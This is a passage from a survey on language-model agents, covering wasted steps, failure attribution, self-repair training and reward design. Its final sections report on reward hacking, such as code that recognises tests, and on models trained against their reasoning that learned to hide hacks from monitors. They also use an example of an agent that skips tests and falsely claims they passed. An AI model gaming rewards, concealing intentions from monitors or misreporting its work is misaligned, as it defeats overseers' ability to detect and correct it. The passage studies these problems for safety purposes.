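The deletion test fails for steps that gather information. Suppose the booking agent compares three airlines and buys from the first. Looking at the other two changed nothing on any website, so the recorded purchase would still work without those steps. They are redundant by the definition, but the agent needed them to find out that the first airline was cheapest.

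A similar problem arises when an action can have several outcomes. *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies* (Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati, 2023) studies plans that specify what to do in each possible state. Deleting a step from such a plan has no clear meaning, since the next action depends on the state that the step produces. The paper instead considers every successful sequence of actions that could follow from a state, and defines an action as required there only if removing it would make all of those sequences invalid. This definition handles uncertain outcomes, but it still depends on the facts an action changes, so it would not capture the value of comparing prices.

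An action may have been useful even if the agent immediately undoes it. *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (Kirsh and Maglio, 1994) is a study of people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. It distinguishes *pragmatic* actions, which bring the player closer to the goal, from *epistemic* actions, which make the problem easier to think about.

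*Epistemic Action Increases With Skill* (Maglio and Kirsh, 1996) followed two beginners at Tetris through about 20 hours of practice each. It reports detailed results for one of them, comparing only the slow parts of each game. This player made unnecessary rotations with 4% of shapes as a beginner, 5% at an intermediate level and 7% as an expert, while also getting faster. Slips of the hand should affect all shapes about equally, but the extra rotations were concentrated on a few. They also tended to occur when a shape reached its final orientation early, after about 0.7 seconds instead of 1.1, probably before the player had decided where to put it. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from one person, but it is a good reason not to count every undone action as a mistake.

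For an agent, a wasted step is better defined as one that neither changed anything the task needed nor could have changed a later choice. Duan and colleagues describe a shopping agent that takes such steps. It has already found that one product is over budget and that another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between the two pages without learning anything new.

### The cost of wasted steps in language-model agents

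Wasted steps cost more than their number suggests, because the model usually rereads the whole history at every step. Suppose the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. A run of n steps then processes

2,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The model reads 230,000 tokens over 20 steps and 135,000 over 15. If five of the 20 steps were unnecessary, removing that quarter of the steps would cut the tokens read by 41%. Many providers charge less for text the model has read before, which reduces the saving in money.

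*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) compared agents that operate a desktop computer with human solutions to the same tasks. Even the best agents took more steps than necessary, and a late step could take three times as long as an early one.

Comparing a run with a reference solution gives only a rough measure of waste. The person who wrote the solution already knew how to do the task, so some of the agent's extra steps may be exploration it needed. Counting repeated actions can flag useful steps, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found, and it misses steps that are useless the first time.

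The most direct way to measure wasted steps is to remove one kind of step and see whether results get worse. For example, Sun and colleagues used a probe to decide when a model needed a tool. The probe reduced tool calls far more than it reduced accuracy, so most, but not all, of the calls it prevented were probably unnecessary.

### Which step caused the failure

Action Elimination needs a plan that works, so it can't explain a failure. The usual approach for failed runs is to ask a language model to read the record and identify the step that caused the failure, a task called *failure attribution*.

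*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures by 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together on general assistant tasks. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, whose runs have at most ten steps. The other, Magentic-One, was designed by hand and has runs of up to 130 steps.

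Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, about 27 minutes per run. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o as the judge. It read the whole run at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining run contained the mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the judge was not given the right answer to the original task. The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on part of the same benchmark.

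| | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole run | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o, halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 39.3 |

Reading the whole run was best for finding the agent at fault, but on short runs all three methods found the mistaken step less often than random guessing would. Knowing the right answer to the task helped, and the step-by-step method then found the step in 25.5% of short runs. Averaged over both kinds of run, with and without the right answer, the best results were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, compared with 11.6% for guessing the step at random.

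These results remain weak even when near misses count as correct. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the labelled one, reading the whole run at once scored 43% on long runs, but random guesses could score as much as 46% because up to eleven steps then count as correct. A combined method that first identified the agent at fault and then searched only that agent's steps reached 12.3% on long runs, using almost nine times as much text as a single reading.

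The newer models are clearly better. Their percentages come from only 63 short and 28 long runs, so 39.3% means they were correct on 11 of the 28 long runs, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is above the best 2025 result on long runs, 13.8% for OpenAI's o1. But if a judge picks the wrong step in most long runs, its answers still aren't reliable enough to act on without a further check.

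Some of the missing information may be inside the judging model. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the labelled step from the activations of seven small models. With Qwen 7B, the probe was right on 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts. They also found the parts of the model that paid most attention to the labelled step in training examples, and steered its answer on a new run towards the step those parts singled out. This raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's own answers to 30.2%.

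The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from labelled runs, while the prompted models had none. A probe could also score well by learning where in a run mistakes usually occur. Subhnil and colleagues found that a rule based only on length could match their probes on a similar task, so it would be useful to test such a rule here too.

Attributing failures is more reliable over many runs than for a single run. On the long runs, all three of the 2025 methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures overall. A builder can learn enough from this to decide which component to improve first.

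The fault may also lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test and the environment first, since a broken dependency or an unstable test can make a correct action look wrong. It also warns that a failure can pass through several components. For example, an outdated document may lead one agent to produce a plausible but wrong plan, which another agent carries out faithfully. If the evidence can't distinguish between the possible causes, the cause should be marked "unresolved".

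### Changing a step and running again

Reading the record of a failed run can suggest which step caused the failure, and changing that step and running the agent again tests whether it did. Zhang and colleagues define a *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success.

However, their definition also allows a reviewer to correct the later actions. Taken literally, this makes almost any mistake decisive. Suppose the booking agent misspells the passenger's name, fixes it two steps later, and then buys a ticket for the wrong day. If a reviewer corrects the spelling and every later action, the run succeeds, although the misspelling did not cause the failure. The experts avoided such conclusions by judging which mistake was most serious. They did not rerun the systems, so the labels in Who&When are informed opinions about what caused each failure.

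A real rerun keeps everything before the suspected step, replaces that step, and lets the agent choose its own later actions. Correcting the spelling would not change the outcome, because the agent would still tend to pick the wrong day. But if the run contained two independent fatal errors, correcting only one would also leave the outcome unchanged, so a reviewer who tests one step at a time could miss both.

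Another problem is that an agent may succeed on a second try by chance, without any correction. Suppose a judge blames a step in each of 100 failed runs and is right in 39 of them, about the rate of Claude Opus 4.8 on long runs. Suppose also that correcting the right step gives the agent a 90% chance of success, while correcting a wrong one leaves it with the 20% chance it would have had anyway.

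| Test | Right steps that pass | Wrong steps that pass | Share of passing steps that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rerun | 39 | 61 | 39% |
| One successful rerun | 35 | 12 | 74% |
| Two successful reruns out of two | 32 | 2 | 93% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a few reruns can make up for a poor judge. The reviewer should also rerun the agent from the same point without the correction, to learn how often it succeeds by chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a similar test for other possible causes of failure. It runs the same candidate solution under a controlled change in the agent, the harness or the environment and checks whether the solution still fails.

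Reruns require an environment that can return to an earlier state, which a live website usually can't do. They also show only where a correction helps most, while a builder may want to know where the agent made the mistake. In the reruns behind Value of Steering, these were often different steps.

### Carrying lessons into later attempts

The idea of storing a lesson from each failure is about as old as PLANEX. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER, the subject of his 1973 MIT doctoral thesis, learned to write small programs for stacking blocks. It ran each program in a simulation, and when something went wrong, it compared the failure with a list of known bug types. It then repaired the program and stored a general test, called a *critic*, that checked later programs for the same bug before they ran.

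For instance, suppose the three blocks start on the table and HACKER has to put A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. HACKER recognised this type of bug, where preparing for one goal undoes another, and put B on C first from then on. The puzzle above, where C starts on top of A, is known as the *Sussman anomaly* because neither order of the two goals gives an efficient plan. Putting A on B before starting on the other goal produces the five moves that Action Elimination shortens to three.

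HACKER could check its lessons because it had an exact model of its blocks and a list of possible bugs. Language-model agents usually have neither, so they write their lessons in ordinary language. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently. It then tries the same task again with this account in its prompt.

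In ALFWorld, the household simulation, an agent using Reflexion solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, while an agent that only retried stopped improving earlier. Reflexion raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. GPT-4 had written its own tests, and on MBPP these more often passed incorrect programs, so the agent stopped before fixing those programs.

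The quality of the failure signal therefore matters as much as that of the reflection. In Reflexion's experiments on questions that require combining several facts, the software retried only answers already identified as wrong. Huang and colleagues criticised this practice in studies of self-correction.

SAGE, the re-planning system that Liu and colleagues compared with LivePlan, lacks such a signal. The model that writes the new plan isn't told whether the first run succeeded, and re-planning helped one coding agent but hurt two. In one case, the first run had fixed the bug, but the new plan told the agent to add code to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without fixing the bug. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent instructed to follow a plan may be unable to recover when the plan is wrong.

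Lessons can also help with different tasks, as memory-based guidance did in Value of Steering, but a lesson used widely can also do widespread damage. Duan and colleagues note that feedback from failed attempts can improve later ones, while stored experiences can spread earlier errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task resembles a stored one, agents tend to produce similar output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake, and storing the new attempt puts the error in memory twice. Even a correct example can mislead an agent when the tasks are only superficially similar. In their experiments, agents did better when the memory included only selected examples and deleted those that had proved unhelpful.

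Suppose the booking agent fails on an airline's website because the site is down for an hour, and stores the lesson "this airline's site does not work". It will avoid the site, so it will never find out that the lesson is wrong. To prevent this, the harness should store each lesson with the run it came from, the evidence for it, the conditions in which it applies and a date to test it again. A builder can measure a lesson's value by running similar tasks with and without it. If the results are the same, the builder should delete the lesson, because every stored lesson takes up space in the prompt.

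## Training agents to notice and repair their own mistakes

Storing a lesson in a prompt doesn't change the model, but training can teach the model to notice and repair mistakes without a reminder. Developers need examples of repair for the model to learn from, or a reward that the agent can't easily get without repairing its mistakes.

### Why clean demonstrations teach little about repair

Developers often begin by training an agent's model on *demonstrations*, recorded runs in which a person or program completes a task. The model learns to predict each recorded action from the goal and everything earlier in the run. Developers usually prefer runs without mistakes, because the model would learn to imitate the mistakes too. As a result, the model isn't trained on the states that its own mistakes lead to.

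Suppose the booking agent learns from 1,000 runs that contain no mistakes. The "From" box never contains the destination in these runs, so the agent has no example of what to do when it does. It has learned only that people choose a date after typing a city. If the agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, about 40% of its 50-step runs will contain at least one unfamiliar state.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *GUI-Reflection* that training on clean data can also weaken abilities a model already had. They measured this early in training, when a model learns to find buttons and describe screens. In one task, they showed the model two successive screenshots and asked whether the action between them had achieved a stated purpose. In another, the model had to choose the action that would undo a given one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

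| | Purpose not achieved | Purpose achieved | Undoing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (InternVL2.5-8B) | 51.1 | 74.5 | 48.3 |
| After ordinary training on screens | 21.6 | 94.4 | 40.7 |
| With examples of checking and undoing | 93.5 | 81.6 | 93.8 |

After ordinary training, the model nearly always answered that the action had worked, so it recognised failures less often than random guessing would. Adding examples of checking and undoing actions more than reversed the decline. These examples came from the same two collections of phone recordings as the test questions, so the last row probably overstates how well the model would do elsewhere.

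Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model learns from being told that it was wrong. The model had to click on a named item, and after each wrong click the researchers pointed out the mistake and let it try again. Within three attempts, the model with ordinary training found 84.8% of the items with this feedback and 87.2% when it made three independent attempts instead, so the feedback didn't help. The model with the extra training found 89.6% with feedback and 87.4% without.

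### Adding mistakes and repairs to the training data

A training example of repair needs a history that contains a mistake, followed by a good next action. Wu and colleagues made such examples automatically from mistake-free recordings of people using phones. In one method, they kept the recorded action and had a language model change the goal so that the action became a plausible mistake. For instance, if the user in a recording selects 14 May, the new goal might be a flight on 15 May. The correct next action is then to go back and change the date. In the other method, they inserted an action that does nothing, such as tapping a label, and added a remark about it to the next step's reasoning.

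Invented mistakes may differ from the ones an agent makes, so in a final stage the agent practised on simulated phones. When a run failed, a language model found the first wrong step. The researchers kept the steps before it as good examples and added two new ones, showing the action the agent should have taken and how it should have reacted one step later, on seeing the result of its mistake.

The researchers trained three versions of the agent on easier tasks and tested them on harder ones. The version without any examples of repair completed 14.6% of the tasks. The version that learned from invented mistakes completed 23.6%, and the version that also learned from its own failed runs completed 34.7%. Better repair may not explain all of the last gain, because the corrected action teaches the agent to avoid the mistake, and the researchers did not test the two new kinds of example separately.

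### Collecting the mistakes that agents make

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu et al., 2026) compared existing training data with about 1,500 runs by 12 agents that operate desktop computers. Most mistakes in the training data, such as a click in the wrong place, were visible immediately. The mistakes agents made in the runs more often involved a bad plan or a wrong belief about progress, and many became visible only several steps later.

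To collect such mistakes, Bu and colleagues developed RoTS, which arranges all the runs on one task as a tree:

1. An agent attempts the task four times from the start, and a judging model marks each run as a success or a failure.
2. In the successful runs, the system finds a fragile state, where the agent often proposes a wrong next action. It returns to that state and lets the agent continue, which may reveal a new way to fail.
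3. In the failed runs, a language model compares each run with its neighbours in the tree, picks out likely mistakes and writes advice. The system returns to one of these states, and an agent with the advice tries to recover.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 for 32 rounds, which gives 68 runs per task.

The choice of a fragile state follows the formula

fragility = (1 − r) + c√(ln(V′ + 1)/(V + 1))

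Here r is the share of the agent's proposed actions that a judging model marks as correct, V is the number of times the system has continued from this state, and V′ is the same count for the state before it. The constant c determines how strongly the system favours states it has rarely continued from. Without the second term, it might return to the same difficult state in every round.

The researchers then kept only the correct steps as training targets, including correct steps from failed runs. Mistakes stayed in the history given to the model as input, so the model learned to respond to them without learning to make them.

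They also built a test, GUI-RobustEval, with 1,216 cases. For each failed run, human experts found the step that caused the failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. The software replays the run through the mistake, often with a few of the steps that followed, and then the agent being tested takes over. The table shows how often agents recognised the mistake immediately and how often they completed the task, in percent.

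| | Recognised the mistake | Completed, 1 step after the mistake | Completed, 5 steps after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 37.2 | 25.9 |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 41.8 | 33.2 |

Every agent did worse after more steps had passed. The first two rows also show how much recovery depends on skills other than detection. Adding Jedi-7B, a small model that works out where on the screen to click, more than doubled GPT-5.1's success without making it notice more mistakes.

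Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery, but their figures contradict this if awareness means recognising the mistake at once. When GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B took over one step after a mistake, it completed 44.2% of the tasks but immediately recognised only about 35% of the mistakes. It may have noticed others later, or repaired them without saying so, as Duan and colleagues observed in other agents.

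On OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, RoTS-32B completed 47.4% of the tasks on average and 33.8% in every one of four attempts. OpenCUA-32B, a model of the same size that learned from human demonstrations, completed 34.1% and 15.5%. Such models differ in size and amount of training data, so a smaller experiment gives better evidence of what the repairs contributed. Four copies of one 7-billion-parameter model each learned from a different set of 100,000 steps.

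| Training data | Completed after a mistake (%) | OSWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human runs, no repairs | 10.4 | 15.3 |
| Human runs, 10% repairs of human mistakes | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| Human runs, 10% repairs of agents' mistakes | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Agents' runs, 10% repairs of agents' mistakes | 22.1 | 21.4 |

The second and third rows differ only in whose mistakes the model learned to repair. Training on repairs of human mistakes raised recovery by about one point, while training on the same number of repairs of agents' mistakes raised it by about nine. The agents' mistakes came from runs by three other agents, not the trained model, so agents seem to share many weaknesses.

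Training on more examples of repair can make an agent worse. When Bu and colleagues raised the share of these examples from 10% to 30%, success on OSWorld fell from 21.4% to 14.8%, lower than with none. They suspect the agent had learned to reflect when there was nothing to repair. Even at 10%, it sometimes wasted steps this way.

### Rewarding a better second answer

Training can also reward results instead of supplying examples. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that earned high rewards. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used this approach to train intrinsic self-correction, which often made answers worse in models without such training. Its method, SCoRe, has a model answer a question, then prompts it to look for mistakes and answer again.

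Simply rewarding correct answers in both attempts can lead to a *collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best first answer and then leave it unchanged. This earns the full reward whenever the first answer is right, so training does little to teach the model how to revise.

SCoRe guards against this with two rounds of training. The first round rewards correct second answers, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore can't raise its reward by improving its first answer, and has to learn to revise. The second round rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct first or second answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second answer is

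r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, the rewards are as follows.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

The bonus rewards the model more for correcting a wrong answer than for repeating its first answer, and penalizes it for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It should affect only the training of the second answer. If it also affected the training of the first, the model would receive a total reward of 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but only 2 for two right ones, so it could gain by making a mistake on purpose. SCoRe's first answers became more accurate, so there is no sign that this happened.

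On competition maths problems, the second attempt raised the trained model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. The model fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training, and the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Most of the improvement in revision came from leaving right answers alone. A collapsed model would also leave right answers alone, but its second attempt would be no more accurate than its first, so the 4.4-point gain is the better measure of what SCoRe taught.

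The experiments with programs also show why a model needs practice on its own mistakes. Training the model to imitate pairs of wrong and right answers worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing faulty programs supplied by the researchers, but it made the model worse at correcting programs it had just written.

The separate second attempt matters less for later reasoning models, which write out long reasoning and can check and revise it many times before they answer. Their training often rewards only the final answer, so a check raises the expected reward whenever it makes that answer more likely to be right. Such models also recover better from planted errors, as Silver and colleagues found when they compared DeepSeek-R1 with Llama 3.3.

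However, reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model shows at least occasionally. Wu and colleagues argue that agents trained on clean demonstrations rarely try to correct themselves, so later reinforcement learning has few corrections to reward. Agents also can't revise an action as freely as a line of reasoning, because the action may already have changed a website or file. And when a task takes many steps, a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped.

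### Rating progress after the run

In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have the agent rate its own progress after a run and use those ratings to reward each step. They first tested whether estimating progress helps an agent without this training. Asking for an estimate before each action lowered DeepSeek's success rate in the simulated shop WebShop from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.8% to 36.3%.

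The same models did better when the prompt included finished runs that they had rated with knowledge of the outcome. DeepSeek then completed 59.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 47.3%. When random numbers replaced the ratings in these examples, the models completed 57.8% and 45.3%, so the ratings themselves contributed about two percentage points. In one run, the agent without examples treated a colour as already selected and estimated its progress at 80%. With the examples, it recognised that the colour was available but not yet selected, and estimated 45%.

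Their training method, RePro, builds on this by having the agent estimate its progress before each action. After the run, the agent reads the whole run and its outcome, then rates each step again. It first learns this routine from examples rated by DeepSeek-V4, then trains by reinforcement learning on its own ratings. Besides being rewarded for completing the task, it is rewarded for each rise in the ratings it makes after the run, and again when its estimates during the run agree with those ratings.

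Suppose the booking agent's later ratings before five actions are 0%, 20%, 10%, 60% and 100%. The second action, which put the city in the wrong box, lowered the rating from 20% to 10%, so it earns a small penalty. If the agent had estimated 40% at that point instead of 10%, it also loses part of the reward for agreement. Moving back and forth earns nothing extra, as with changes in value.

The table shows WebShop results for three sizes of Qwen2.5. The comparison agents also estimated their progress, but their training rewarded only the outcome. The rating gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between the progress ratings of successful and failed runs at the same step.

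| | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, outcome reward only | 67.2% | 68.2% | 74.7% |
| Success, RePro | 76.1% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Rating gap, outcome reward only | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Rating gap, RePro | 6.4 | 31.6 | 19.3 |

The gains in success are fairly solid. When the researchers repeated the training three times for the two smaller models, the advantage stayed at about 10 points. The initial examples account for only part of this advantage. When the agents received these examples but then trained on outcomes alone, their best results were 4.7 to 6.6 points below RePro's.

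The gains were less clear elsewhere. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, RePro raised the largest model's success rate from 91.4% to 97.5%, but a simpler method that only penalised progress estimates in the wrong format raised it to 97.8%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RePro achieved 81.6% and the simpler method 79.2%. The smallest model benefited more from RePro in ALFWorld, where it achieved 96.0%, compared with 88.1% with the simpler method.

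The rating gaps are weak evidence that the agents became better at monitoring themselves. RePro's ratings in the table come from agents that already knew whether the run had succeeded, while the comparison agents had to estimate their progress during the run. An agent that knows the outcome can produce a large gap just by giving failed runs lower ratings, though the smallest model's ratings for successful and failed runs still differed by only 6.4 points. To find out whether monitoring improved, the researchers would have to compare the estimates that both kinds of agent made during the run.

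### When a monitoring signal becomes a reward

When training rewards a monitoring signal, an agent can increase its reward by doing better work or by changing the signal without changing the work. In RePro, the same model produces both the estimates and the later ratings, so it could make them agree by always giving numbers that rise steadily with the step count. The two larger models' ratings did follow nearly a straight line in successful runs, but they fell much more often in failed runs, so the agents were not just counting steps. Even so, a builder can no longer treat the ratings as an independent check after this training.

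The danger is greater when a signal can reveal misconduct. *Reward hacking* means earning a reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Such shortcuts often appear in a reasoning model's written reasoning, where a monitor can find them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions.

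In October 2026, Google described a training run in which this seems to have happened. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

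Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. A careful reader could still see most hacks at the end, perhaps because the model described them in fewer or different words.

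Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The run with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs.

Similar accidents have happened at other companies. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected two other models. OpenAI investigated its own accident and presented evidence that the exposure had not made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading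 CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. Exposure therefore doesn't always lead to measurable concealment, but a developer can detect concealment only with a check that training did not reward.

### Rewarding an honest report

A reward for honesty may work better if it can't affect the reward for the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced a method that keeps the two rewards separate and tested it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is asked for a *confession*. According to Quartz, the model must list every explicit and implicit instruction, say whether it followed each one, and point out any invented facts or shortcuts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness.

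Suppose an agent skips the tests for a program and claims that they passed. The program looks right, so the agent's answer earns a reward of 1. An accurate confession also earns 1, and a false one earns 0.

| | Answer | Confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the skipped tests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Admits them, with separate rewards | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Admits them, and loses the reward for the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

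The agent is rewarded separately for its answer and for admitting what it did, because it would gain nothing from an admission that made it lose the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar of OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can report itself and still keep the reward it got by misbehaving.

For the same reason, confessions don't discourage shortcuts. If running the tests gave the agent only a 90% chance of a good answer, its average total reward would be 1.9, less than the 2 it gets for skipping them and admitting it. A developer still has to use the confessions to find and fix the flaw in the task's reward, without penalizing the model for what it confesses, because that would teach it to stop confessing.

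The method also depends on the model that scores the confessions. If that model can't tell that the agent skipped the tests, a false confession scores as high as an honest one. OpenAI's researchers assume that admitting misbehaviour is usually easier for a model than inventing a convincing cover story, and their experiments gave this some support, especially for serious misbehaviour. But eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* points out that the experiments were relatively small and the confessions not always accurate. It adds that more capable models might learn to seem honest while still cheating.

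Confessions also work better for shortcuts a model knows it took than for mistakes it has not noticed. If the booking agent believes the "From" box is for the destination, it can honestly report that it followed every instruction, but the user will still have a ticket from the wrong city.
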